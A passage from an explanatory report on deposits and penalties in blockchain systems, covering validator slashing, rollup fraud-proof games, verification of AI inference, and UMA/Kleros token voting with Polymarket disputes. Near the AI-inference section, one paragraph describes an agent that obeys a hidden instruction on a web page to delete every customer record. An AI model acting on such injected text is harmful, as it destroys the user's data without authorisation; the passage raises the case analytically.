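Most networks do all of this without a hearing. Ethereum's 36-day wait would leave time for one, but under the specification the wait is used only to count other offenders, and nobody can cancel a slashing. Ankr's mistake was public and the company admitted it within hours, but this did not change the penalty.

Polkadot delays a slash before taking the money, and token holders can vote through its governance system to cancel it in the meantime. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* gives a range from 0.01 to 100 per cent of the deposit, and a slash may also fall on nominators, people who back a validator with their own tokens. The power to cancel is most useful when a bug in the network's own code has caused a fault that no operator could have prevented. An automatic rule would punish everyone affected, and might treat their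 simultaneous failures as collusion.

Review works only if the deposit stays locked until the decision. It also requires trusting the people who decide, and nominators who stand to lose tokens can vote for leniency. Slashed tokens go to the Dynamic Allocation Pool, a shared blockchain account that Polkadot introduced in March 2026, so whoever benefits from that account gains when a slash is upheld.

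A reviewer who excuses accidental double-signing must be able to tell it from an attack. Alston and colleagues warn that penalising only malicious acts would lead to many wrong verdicts, because attackers try to disguise what they are doing. In the Ankr case, the signatures would have looked the same if the company had double-signed on purpose. Its explanation was believable mainly because 39 validators were too few to achieve anything. A group with a third of the stake could hardly make that argument. It is easier to judge whether the network's own code was at fault, since anyone can inspect the code and reproduce the bug.

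The smaller network Q gives people more discretion. Its constitution lists the conditions for a penalty in advance, but a person has to propose each slashing, and reviewers called root nodes decide its size. Root nodes apply for the role, often by revealing their identity and expertise. They can impose a small penalty on an operator who made a careless mistake, which is impossible with a fixed percentage, but a validator facing a large loss also knows whom to lobby or bribe. Alston and colleagues found such arrangements too rare to compare their results with those of automatic penalties.

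## Rollups and AI inference: deposits behind claims about a computation

A false claim about a computation is harder to catch than a validator who signs two contradictory messages. The two signatures prove the validator's fault on their own, whereas a wrong answer can look just like a right one until somebody repeats the work. Optimistic rollups, which are blockchains built on top of Ethereum, put a deposit behind each claimed answer and rely on outsiders to repeat the work and object if the answer is wrong. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the three leading ones, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion in February 2025. Researchers have adapted the method to AI inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer.

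Rollups exist because computing on Ethereum is expensive. A rollup runs transactions on its own machines and stores a compressed copy of them on Ethereum. Ethereum doesn't calculate their result, so on Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum network, a proposer posts an assertion about once an hour. The assertion is a claim about everyone's balances and other data after the latest transactions, and the proposer locks a deposit behind it. Others have about a week, called the challenge period, to post a conflicting assertion with a deposit of their own. If nobody does, the rollup's contracts on Ethereum accept the assertion and release any withdrawals that depend on it. If there is a dispute, the losing side forfeits its deposit.

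If a false assertion survived the week, whoever posted it could take all the money that users had moved onto the rollup. One honest challenger is enough to stop it, but an attacker with enough of Ethereum's stake might keep that challenger's transactions out of blocks for days. Arbitrum describes seven days as the longest this censorship could last before the Ethereum community intervened.

### Narrowing a dispute to one instruction

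Ethereum doesn't have the capacity to rerun an hour of transactions to settle a dispute, but it can rerun one instruction. Suppose Alice and Bob start from the same balances, run the same eight instructions and report different results. They compare their states after instruction 4 and find that they match, so the disagreement must come from a later instruction. The states differ after instruction 6 but match after instruction 5. A smart contract then has to run only instruction 6, starting from the state they agree on. Finding that instruction took three comparisons, and doubling the number of instructions adds only one more.

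Arbitrum's *BoLD* describes how the network plays this bisection game at three levels. The first level covers up to 2²⁶ blocks of transactions and ends with one disputed block. The second divides that block into up to 2¹⁹ segments, and the third divides one segment into 2²³ single instructions. Finding the disputed instruction in a computation of about 300 quintillion instructions therefore takes at most 26 + 19 + 23 = 68 halvings.

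Before the halving starts, each side publishes a fingerprint computed from its whole list of intermediate states. The fingerprint lets that side prove later that a given state is on the list, but prevents it from changing the list. To prevent stalling, each claim has a clock that runs while no rival claim contests it, and a claim wins once its clock has accumulated a full challenge period.

The work of a dispute is cheap. *Fraud Proof Protocols* estimated about 1.3 ETH in transaction fees for one path through a simplified version of the dispute game, with 26 halvings and a cryptographic proof at the end. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* puts the computing cost of the heaviest stage of a dispute at about $2.50.

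The game works because the computation is deterministic, so everyone who runs the standard software on the same transactions gets the same result. An honest proposer can lose its deposit only if there is a bug or if neither it nor anyone else responds in time. The mistakes that cost Ethereum's validators money, such as running two machines with one key, are harmless here because two honest machines post the same assertion.

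### The price of a delay

A proposer who is certain to lose a dispute can still do damage, because the dispute delays everyone's withdrawals. Under Arbitrum's old rules, an honest party had to defeat its challengers one at a time, so an attacker with several accounts could lengthen the delay by challenging from one after another. Arbitrum replaced those rules in 2025 with BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), which runs all disputes at once. BoLD also ties each claim to a version of the chain's history instead of to a person, so if one party goes offline during a dispute, another party defending the same history can continue from the last move.

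According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, the longest delay is two challenge periods, plus two days in which a Security Council may intervene and a small allowance for computing. With challenge periods of 6.4 days, the total is about fifteen days. Additional attackers cannot prolong the defence, though they can make it more expensive.

Arbitrum based the proposer's deposit on the harm from one extra week of delay. In October 2024 the contract held about $3.4 billion of users' money. If all of it could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, a week's delay would cost its owners $3.27 million. The deposit is 3,600 ETH, worth about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used then, so an attacker would lose nearly three times what the delay would cost the owners.

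The same deposit is tiny compared with what a thief could take. A proposer who risks $9.2 million for a chance at $3.4 billion breaks even at a 0.27 per cent chance that nobody objects. Almost all the protection against theft therefore comes from the near-certainty of a challenge, and the same deposit would provide less security in a system with fewer watchers.

A rich attacker can also keep posting false claims until the honest side runs out of money for fees, an attack described by Cartesi, another rollup developer. BoLD therefore requires a further deposit of 555 ETH to open a dispute at the second level and 79 ETH at the third, and refunds the honest side. Arbitrum calculates that an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend, even when Ethereum's fees are very high, though the FAQ gives a ratio of ten. A ratio of 1,000 would require an opening deposit of a million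 ETH, or $2.56 billion.

Base's *Bond Incentives* sets bonds according to the cost of answering a claim rather than the cost of delay. The first bond covers 400,000 gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, or roughly double what a reply uses. Bonds rise to 300 million gas at the deepest level. At the fee the specification assumes, they range from 0.08 to 60 ETH. These bonds protect challengers from being outspent, but the first is far too small to compensate for delaying billions of dollars by a week.

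High deposits also limit who can take part. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* proposes three tests for a dispute protocol: whether it rejects every false result, whether it settles quickly, and whether people without much money or hardware can defend a correct result. Arbitrum tries to meet the third test by letting strangers pool their money behind an assertion. For its smaller network, Nova, Arbitrum recommended keeping a list of approved validators, because a deposit large enough to discourage delay would have been a large fraction of the roughly $46 million on that network. An AI marketplace with many small jobs would have the same problem.

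Arbitrum also chose ether over its own token, ARB, for the deposits. If an attacker seemed to have a chance of winning, the price of ARB might fall, which would make the next false claim cheaper to post and a win more likely.

### Disputes in live use

There is little public evidence that anyone who tried to steal has incurred these penalties. Arbitrum offers an interactive replay of real bisections recorded on a blockchain, so people have used the dispute process outside simulations. But those disputes may have been rehearsals rather than responses to attempted theft.

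Some systems have never been able to punish anyone. L2BEAT, a site that assesses rollups, reports that one dispute system is "deployed but is not functional". The program meant to replay disputed transactions crashes because its built-in list omits that network's identification number. Such an omission causes no trouble until someone needs to challenge a false assertion.

People can also overrule the automated dispute process. When Optimism opened its disputes to everyone, its Security Council could still limit them to approved participants again and reset withdrawals, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*. This power protects users if a bug lets a false claim win, but it also makes a committee the final judge, at least in an emergency.

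### Why check when every claim is true?

A quiet record may mean that the checkers are doing their job or that there are none. Suppose checking a claim costs *c* and a checker who catches a false one earns *R*. If a fraction π of claims are false, a check earns π*R* on average, so it pays only when

π ≥ *c*/*R*.

With *c* = 1 and *R* = 100, at least 1 per cent of claims must be false for checking to pay. If cheating is rarer than that, a checker who cares only about money stops checking, and cheating becomes attractive again. This is called the verifier's dilemma. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) modelled it formally and concluded that rollups' incentives do not match the behaviour they rely on.

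Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) calculated the equilibrium of such a contest in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*. In their model, the checker also has a deposit, *L*, which it loses if a false claim gets through, and the proposer gains *U* from a successful theft. A checker who always checked would deter all cheating and then have no reason to check, so both sides act at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. The proposer cheats with probability π = *c*/(*R* + *L*), and the checker checks with probability α = *U*/(*R* + *U*).

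According to the formula for α, increasing the proposer's deposit makes checking less frequent, even though the deposit is also the checker's reward. Take *c* = 1, *L* = 0 and *U* = 1,000. With a deposit of 100, the proposer cheats on 1 per cent of claims and the checker inspects 91 per cent. With a deposit of 200, cheating falls to 0.5 per cent and inspections fall to 83 per cent. Doubling the deposit halves cheating but reduces undetected cheating by only a twelfth, because fewer claims are inspected.

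Adding more checkers doesn't help either. Mamageishvili and Felten calculated the following for a case where checking costs $1, the proposer deposits $1 million, each checker deposits $100,000 and there is $1 billion to steal.

| Checkers | Chance that each one checks | False claims per million | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 68.3% | 4.1 | 0.1% |
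| 12 | 43.7% | 5.3 | 0.1% |

Each new checker has to share the reward and can hope that somebody else will do the work. As more checkers join, the chance that nobody checks stays the same and cheating becomes more common. A network still needs more than one checker because machines fail, but a large number of listed checkers is poor evidence that the network is safe.

At one claim an hour, the rate in the first row implies a false claim about once every 125 years. A rollup's clean record over a few years is therefore what the model predicts with one self-interested checker, but the record would look the same if no thief had tried yet.

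In practice, checkers do not receive the whole deposit. If they did, an attacker could post a false assertion from one account, challenge it from another and get the deposit back after causing a week's delay. BoLD gives 1 per cent of the seized money to those who put up challenge bonds and sends the rest to the treasury of Arbitrum's token holders. In the simple example with *R* = 100, a 1 per cent bounty would pay 1, and checking would break even only if every claim were false. The result is less extreme for Arbitrum because its deposit is so large. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) values the deposit at $9.8 million, which would make the bounty about $98,000. A checker paying $1 an hour for a computer would break even with one false assertion every eleven years, if it didn't have to share the bounty and could raise the bonds when it needed them. Even this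 estimate may be optimistic, because *Hollow Victory* (2025) describes how a proposer under challenge can reduce both its own losses and the challenger's profit.

The only incentive in these models is money from the protocol. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to do better than the models predict, because some people check out of altruism or to protect their reputation. Arbitrum adds that everyone with funds on the network has a reason to defend it, and that its ordinary nodes check assertions by default and alert their owners to false ones. An exchange that already runs a node for its own business can therefore check assertions at almost no extra cost.

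### Planted errors and paid checkers

A designer can make checking worthwhile by planting false claims slightly more often than the break-even rate. In the simple example, about one claim in a hundred would be a plant, and whoever caught it would earn 100. The rewards would average about 1 per claim, as much as a check costs. If checkers also lose deposits for missing a plant, fewer plants are needed, but checkers must be paid for the capital they lock up. On a rollup, a plant that looked real would also delay real withdrawals, and the designer would have to be ready to defeat it if nobody else did.

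Mamageishvili and Felten's other proposal pays checkers for attention. The proposer commits to its result without revealing it and publishes a random number. That number, a checker's secret key and the result the checker calculates together determine whether it must reply, so a checker who skips the calculation cannot tell whether a reply is due. Checkers earn a payment for replying correctly and lose a deposit if they fail to reply when required. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes a similar randomised test with penalties for checkers who don't respond.

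Suppose a check costs 1, a correct reply earns 50 after fees, and a missed reply forfeits 50. A checker then does better by checking than by idling if the protocol calls on it for more than one claim in a hundred. But at that rate it earns an average of 0.5 per claim for work that costs 1, so it would do better to leave. To make staying worthwhile, the protocol must call on it for more than one claim in fifty. Whatever the mix of rewards and penalties, each checker must on average recover the cost of its work and capital. If that cost is $1 an hour, each checker must earn at least $8,760 a year.

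The payments may also go to fewer people than they appear to, because one operator can register thirty identities, do the calculation once and reply thirty times. Anchuri and colleagues, who work at or with Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, calculated when this stops being worthwhile. If the total reward never falls as identities join, one identity per operator is stable only when there are at most 1 + 2*d*/*c* operators, where *d* is the cost of each extra identity and *c* is the cost of running a node.

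They proposed requiring every identity to produce its own cryptographic proof for every block, so that adding an identity is no longer nearly free. With proofs of standard length, *d* is $0.91 an hour and *c* is $1, which gives a limit of two operators. Proofs sixteen times longer would raise the limit to 29, but everyone would have to do much more work that has no other purpose.

The alternative is to reduce the reward when too many identities join. In one example, 30 identities share $90 an hour. Thirty operators with one identity each would be stable under this rule, but under a similar budget, fifteen operators with two identities each could also be stable. A saboteur could also end everyone's pay by registering two more identities, for less than $3 an hour, because the example's formula reduces the whole reward to zero at 32 identities.

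### The same model, slightly different numbers

Such deposits could also be used in AI inference, where an operator paid to run a large model could secretly run a smaller one and keep the savings. The operator might post a deposit, publish its answer and let others check it by rerunning the model, although two correct runs of the same model on the same input may produce different answers.

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format can only represent every eighth whole number at that size and the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among many units and combines their partial results in an order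 that depends on the chip and its software. *TAO* (2025) lists this as a cause of differing results, along with software that merges several operations into one and variation in how the hardware schedules its work.

Most such differences are tiny, but a language model can amplify them. It writes by repeatedly scoring the possible next words or word fragments. Even if it is set to always choose the highest-scoring one, a rounding difference can change its choice when two scores are almost equal, and every later word is then chosen based on different text. If this happened at one word in 10,000, about 10 per cent of 1,000-word answers would diverge.

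An exact comparison would treat these differences as fraud. A bisection game between two honest operators with different chips would end at the first operation where their chips rounded differently, and the referee would take the deposit of whichever operator's result didn't match the referee's own. A challenger could exploit this by looking for honest operators with unusual hardware, and a bigger deposit would only increase the amount those operators lost.

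### Exact operations, tolerances, trusted chips and proofs

One remedy is to make everyone round in the same way. *Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, comes with a library called RepOps that makes machine-learning operations deterministic. Several operators run the same job, and if they disagree, a referee narrows the dispute much as a rollup does. Honest operators then match exactly, so rounding no longer causes false triggers. However, they have to give up their hardware makers' own routines, and *TAO* puts the cost of reproducible libraries in speed and engineering at "non-trivial". (It proposes a rival method.)

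*Verde* needs at least one honest operator per job and warns that operators who rent the same data centre may fail together. It leaves open how to pay the operators. Using a smart contract as the referee would be awkward because Ethereum's virtual machine has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

*TAO* instead lets operators keep their usual software and accepts results within a margin of error. It sets a separate margin for each operation in the network, such as a matrix multiplication, and narrows a dispute to one operation before checking it. It combines a worst-case limit, derived from the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, with a tighter threshold set at a high percentile of the errors measured on real hardware. An honest run should never exceed the worst-case limit, but that limit has to be loose, which leaves some room for cheating.

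The tighter threshold catches more cheats, but it is set so that some honest results fall outside it. At the 99.9th percentile, one honest comparison in a thousand would fail, and over 1,000 independent comparisons an honest operator would have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once. Real errors aren't independent, and a designer can widen the margin or require stronger evidence before slashing. But the error measurements need updating for each new chip, or honest operators with the newest hardware may look like cheats.

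With trusted hardware, a protected part of the chip runs the program and signs a statement identifying that program, so nobody else has to repeat the work and compare numbers. Rounding therefore cannot trigger a penalty, but customers must trust the chip's maker and rely on nobody having extracted the signing key. Base uses such chips in its rollup to cancel some invalid claims faster, with cryptographic proofs as the fallback.

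A cryptographic proof of correct execution requires no trust in a chip and no honest challenger. The operator attaches a short proof that anyone can check quickly, and a false result has practically no chance of passing. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Anchuri and colleagues measured simpler proofs on Arbitrum, which establish only that a node knows the intermediate values of a computation. A proof covering about a million values took roughly 0.7 seconds of machine time, and producing one for every block used 2.9 hours of machine time per hour. A language model with eight billion parameters performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, and a proof of inference has to cover all of them. A provider might accept that much computation for one large payment, but hardly for every line of a conversation.

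Deposits with spot checks remain attractive because they avoid most of this cost, but somebody still has to do the checking. On a rollup, one check protects every user for an hour, and many users can do it themselves. An AI answer usually matters to one customer, who bought it because they lacked the hardware to run the model. A full check costs about as much as the answer, so checking every answer roughly doubles the price. Planted errors work better for AI inference than on a rollup, because a customer can ask a question whose answer is already known without delaying anyone else's work.

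A challenge period is also less useful when an agent acts on the answer before the period ends. A rollup holds withdrawals until the period is over, so users who catch a false claim in time suffer only a delay. If an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file because of a false answer, the operator can lose its deposit after a successful challenge, but it may be too late to undo the action.

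Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. Suppose the agent from the database example reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to delete every customer record, and obeys. If the original operator ran the model correctly, any honest operator who reran it on that page would get the same harmful command, so the original operator would keep its deposit. The proof wouldn't show that the customer authorised the deletion or that the text on the page could be trusted.

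## Token votes and restaking: penalties for faults that no program can prove

Proof that an agent ran the right model does not show that it did the job well. Suppose a customer pays $500 for a market report and receives forty pages of accurate but useless facts. The operator thinks the report meets the brief, the customer disagrees, and no outsider can settle the dispute by repeating a calculation. A program also cannot settle many questions about public events, because the answers depend on how people interpret a treaty or a press release. If a deposit depends on such a question, someone has to judge the answer, and that person may be careless or have taken a bribe.

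Two blockchain services, UMA and Kleros, put these questions to strangers who hold their tokens. Both reward voters who side with the majority and take some of the stake of those who don't, so the voters also have deposits at risk.

### From a bonded answer to a vote

UMA is an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to smart contracts. It is best known for settling bets on Polymarket, a website where people trade shares in the answers to yes-or-no questions. Each share pays $1 if its answer is right and nothing otherwise.

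Polymarket sends UMA the question when it opens a market. Once the event seems to have happened, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) put the bond at $750. As on a rollup, the answer stands unless somebody posts a bond and disputes it within a set time, here two hours according to Fortune (2024). On Polymarket, a first dispute only restarts the procedure, and a second one sends the question to UMA's token holders.

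Only people who have staked UMA tokens can vote, and their votes are weighted by stake. According to Polymarket Guide's *Voting*, they submit encrypted votes during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24. An answer wins if turnout reaches a minimum and more than half of the votes support it, as OpenZeppelin (2022) described in a security audit. A proposer whose answer loses the vote forfeits the bond. UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains that voters earn newly issued tokens for staking and lose some of their stake if they vote wrongly or fail to vote. When this version started in 2023, the standard penalty was 0.1 per cent of the stake. A vote counts as wrong if it disagrees with the winning answer, because the program has nothing else to compare it with.

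Kleros, which has run on Ethereum since 2018, uses small juries. To be eligible, people stake its token, PNK, in a court for a particular kind of dispute. A program then picks jurors at random, with odds proportional to their stakes. A case usually starts with three jurors. The losing party can pay for an appeal, which brings in twice as many jurors plus one, so three become seven and then fifteen. Jurors who voted against the final verdict lose part of their stake to those who voted for it, so a juror in the first round has to consider what a later jury would decide.

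The table gives the chance that a jury reaches the wrong verdict if dishonest holders always vote for it and everyone else votes correctly.

| Jurors | Dishonest holders own 25% of the stake | Dishonest holders own 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 65% |
| 7 | 7% | 71% |
| 15 | 2% | 79% |

Appeals help the honest side only while it holds most of the stake. They also cost money. If every juror earned $20, the 25 jurors in the first three rounds would cost as much as the $500 market report.

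### Paying voters to agree

The reason for rewarding agreement comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who want to coordinate but can't communicate often settle on whatever answer seems most obvious. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main station. If strangers have to give the same answer to a factual question, the truth is the obvious choice, whereas they would have to agree on a lie in advance.

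Suppose a voter earns *P* for siding with the majority, loses *D* otherwise, and believes that the majority will vote truthfully with probability *t*. A truthful vote is worth *tP* − (1 − *t*)*D* on average, and a false one is worth (1 − *t*)*P* − *tD*. The difference is (2*t* − 1)(*P* + *D*), so the truthful vote is better exactly when *t* is above one half.

The size of the deposit doesn't affect that threshold. A larger *D* only gives voters a stronger reason to join whichever side they expect to win, and if they expect a false majority, honest voters stand to lose more. The penalty is meant to enforce truthful voting, but it applies to anyone who votes with the minority. On an easy question, those are usually the voters who voted falsely. On a hard one, a voter who notices a clause that everyone else missed may lose money for it, and can do better by finding out what the largest holders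 think.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it succeeds

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described a way to overturn such a vote that the computer scientist Andrew Miller had devised. In the basic version voters post no deposit. They earn *P* if they agree with the majority and nothing if they don't. The attacker promises *P* plus a little more, ε, to everyone who votes falsely, but only if the false answer loses. With *P* = 10 and ε = 1, a single voter faces these payoffs:

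| | Vote truthfully | Vote falsely, no bribe | Vote falsely, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote truthfully | *P* = 10 | 0 | *P* + ε = 11 |
| Most others vote falsely | 0 | *P* = 10 | *P* = 10 |

Without the bribe, the voter does best by joining the majority. With it, a false vote pays 11 instead of 10 if the others vote truthfully, and 10 instead of 0 if they don't. Voting falsely is now the dominant choice because it pays more whatever the others do. If everybody reasons this way, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. Voters don't have to believe that the attack will succeed, since the attacker pays them if it fails.

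The attacker must make the promise credible, for instance by locking the money in a smart contract. With 1,000 voters, at most 499 can vote falsely and lose, so 5,489 would cover every possible claim, and the attacker gets it all back if the plan works.

Deposits raise the bribe that must be promised. If a minority voter also loses *D*, the bribe must exceed *P* + *D*. Buterin described a scheme by Paul Sztorc in which the penalty grows as the vote gets closer, until a minority of just under half loses its entire deposit. A briber would then have to promise more than the deposits are worth. UMA's original penalty of 0.1 per cent adds only a thousandth of the stake to the required bribe.

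The payoff table leaves out the fall in the token's price that a scandal would cause, which may lead a large holder to refuse the bribe. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows why fear of a price drop protects a blockchain less than one might expect when someone tries to bribe its miners. A small miner's decision barely changes the chance that an attack succeeds, and most of the damage falls on other people. If the same holds for token voters, many small holders are cheaper to bribe than a few large ones, though a few large holders can fix a vote among themselves without a bribe.

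### Appeals, forks and secret ballots

Buterin considered letting each round of voting decide who had earned the rewards in the round before, so that a briber would have to corrupt every later round too. But if the briber pays the voters in some distant round whichever side wins, voters in the preceding round will expect them to reward false votes. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present one, so corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one. Kleros has few rounds, and its juries grow from one round to the next. A briber can't know who will serve on them, though a smart contract could make a standing offer to whomever the program picks.

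No rule inside the system can punish a majority that controls the result. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, noted that an attacker large enough to succeed may pay nothing. Supporters of the honest answer can punish the majority from outside the system with a fork. They copy the token's ledger, remove the false voters' stakes from the copy and ask everyone to treat it as the real token. If users agree, the bribed voters hold only the old token, which is now worthless, so a bribe has to cover their whole stake.

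Users have to study the dispute before choosing a side of the fork, which they might do for a fraud worth hundreds of millions of dollars but probably wouldn't for a $500 report. A fork also can't recover dollars that a betting market has already paid to the wrong side, because it copies only the voting token.

Secret ballots look like a more practical defence, but they would have to stay secret permanently to stop Miller's bribe, which pays out only after the vote is over. Asianet Newsable's *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity* (2025) relays UMA's argument that a briber can't verify a vote if nobody sees the running tally. UMA's encryption makes it harder to copy other voters, but voters publish their choices on the second day, so a smart contract can read them and pay accordingly. Permanent secrecy would require cryptography that also hides the rewards and penalties, since anyone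 who can see which voters lost money can work out how they voted.

Voters could also agree to collect the bribe while still making the truth win, but such an agreement is hard to sustain. In the example above, suppose 100 voters agree that 51 will vote truthfully and 49 falsely. The truth wins, the 51 earn 10 each from the system, and the 49 collect 11 each from the attacker. The group does very well, but each truthful voter could earn 11 by switching sides. Once two of them switch, the false answer wins and the attacker pays nobody. Buterin found that mixing the two votes at random fails for the same reason, because if the false vote pays slightly more, it is best to cast it every time.

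None of these replies removes the problem, though large deposits and credible forks make an attack more expensive. Buterin noted that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough miners are unwilling to cooperate with an attacker. He thought that these votes might work in practice too.

### The Ukraine minerals market

Polymarket's best-known disputed result, which involved no proven bribe, came from a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April 2025. Someone proposed "yes" as the result, others disputed it, and UMA's token holders voted for "yes", although the two governments had reached no agreement. Between 24 and 25 March, the probability implied by the price of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent.

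Suspicion fell on a large holder. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identified the wallet BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens. ForkLog relayed a claim by the journalist Colin Wu that one person had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, or 25 per cent of the votes. The two figures are compatible if the wallet was one of the three. But a quarter of the votes can't win alone, so other holders must have cast at least another quarter for the same outcome.

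An X user quoted in *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* blamed negligence instead, saying that Polymarket clarified how to interpret the rules only after all the voters had committed their votes and could no longer change them. That would explain why other holders also voted "yes", but the claim comes from one anonymous critic.

The sums involved aren't clear evidence of a plot either. The most successful bettor made about $55,000 and the biggest loser lost about $73,000, while 1.3 million tokens would have cost over $2 million. Nobody would buy that many tokens to win this one market. But the owner had been collecting them for more than a year and would still have them afterwards. At a penalty of 0.1 per cent, voting for the losing side would have cost that wallet 1,300 tokens, or about $2,000. The proposer's $750 bond was also a small obstacle, since a trader who stood to make $55,000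 from a wrong answer could profitably risk it on a 1.4 per cent chance of success.

Polymarket said that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification", but it refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure. UMA's rules penalized the voters who had refused to vote "yes", even though Polymarket itself thought they were right. This false trigger was part of the design, since the program treats every minority vote as wrong.

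### Fewer people may propose answers

UMA first responded in May 2025, when it began showing clarifications to voters. In August, token holders approved a larger change. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new contract, managed by Polymarket, that let Polymarket restrict who could propose answers. Disputes still went to UMA's voters.

The first whitelist had 37 addresses, according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months, with more than 95 per cent of them accurate. By November the list had grown to 177. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent in the first month.

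Losing a place on the list probably costs a busy proposer more than the $750 bond, so the list should make proposers more careful. But UMA measured its own reform over a single month, and the mix of questions may also have changed. Users quoted by Polymarket Guide objected that most listed addresses belonged to bots and that the real weakness was in checking the answers. The minerals market supports the second objection, since traders disputed the proposal and the vote still upheld the proposal.

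### What a majority costs

If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes in March 2025, a majority required just over 10 million. These would have cost some $15 million at about $1.55 a token, the price implied by the cost of BornTooLate.eth's holdings. An undated estimate in Definalist's *outcome of the polymarket is determined by the votes of UMA voters* put the cost at $44 million, at $2.50 a token. A buyer could resell the tokens afterwards and would lose only the fall in their value. But buying half of the voting stake would drive the price up, and a scandal might then leave it far lower.

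Miller's bribe would be much cheaper to offer. To cover a 0.1 per cent penalty on 10 million tokens, the attacker would have to promise about $15,500, plus whatever rewards those voters would give up.

These sums looked reasonably safe beside a $7 million market. By June 2026, bets on a single question had passed $345 million, according to Daily Tribune's *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (2026). That figure overstates what an attacker could win, because it counts every trade and the same share can be traded many times. But even a tenth of it would have exceeded the cost of a majority at the 2025 price.

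Buying votes may also be unnecessary when voters have already bet on the outcome. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* carries a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026 that linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets held over half of the votes in most disputes, and UMA's rules allow both this concentration and voting by people who have bet on the outcome.

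A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from people who had lost bets. Polymarket said that only 0.2 per cent of its contracts reach a vote. One voter, who goes by "Scout", admitted to betting on disputes he voted on, and argued that people without a stake in the outcome spent "five minutes max" on research. He has a point, since a penalty of 0.1 per cent gives a small holder little reason to read a long contract, but a bet rewards a voter for getting one particular answer accepted, whether or not it is true.

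The investigation also counted more than 1,150 disputes in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The early fall in the number of disputes did not last, but trading had also grown rapidly, so the increase doesn't show that the list of approved proposers failed.

### Two disputes in June 2026

One of the larger disputes was over a bitcoin sale that nobody denied had happened. Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, sold 32 coins in the last week of May. A Polymarket market on whether it would sell any by 31 May had more than $60 million in trading. As Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* explains, the company did not disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket announced that the sale had not been confirmed within the time allowed, and the result of the vote was "no".

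According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, two traders sued Polymarket, alleging that it changed the question after the event and kept control of the result despite handing the vote to UMA. No court has ruled on these claims, but the case illustrates how much influence whoever writes and interprets the rule still has. Voters who want to be in the majority have good reason to follow an official clarification, even if they would have read the original wording differently.

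The Iran market's contract required an agreement that ended hostilities permanently, and traders disagreed about whether the one the United States and Iran announced in mid-June qualified. Ámbito's *El acuerdo entre EEUU e Irán dejó en suspenso millones de dólares* reported that some traders cited the 60-day reopening of the Strait of Hormuz as evidence that the deal was temporary. Others relied on the announced "immediate and permanent termination of military operations". The article also cited a Bloomberg analysis in which nine wallets held over half of the tokens used to vote on such disputes.

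More than 99 per cent of the voting power backed "yes" on the contract for 15 June, according to *Trump'ın tek bir cümlesi Polymarket'teki 120 milyon dolarlık pazarı karıştırdı*, a Turkish news report. That week Trump called the agreement a memorandum and said he might resume bombing if he didn't like it. The market settled as "yes". NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) put the total at nearly $480 million.

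UMA's voters debate the question in a public chat before they vote, and they lose money by dissenting. Once the largest holders have made their views known, a near-unanimous vote is likely whichever answer is right. A 99 per cent vote is therefore not the strong evidence it would be if thousands of people had reached their views independently.

The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) describes a new Polymarket system, planned for new markets from 2 November 2026, that can take answers from the oracle service Chainlink or other sources as well as from UMA. Automated data will help with prices and sports scores, but it can't settle disputes over the meaning of a word like "permanent".

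### One deposit behind several services

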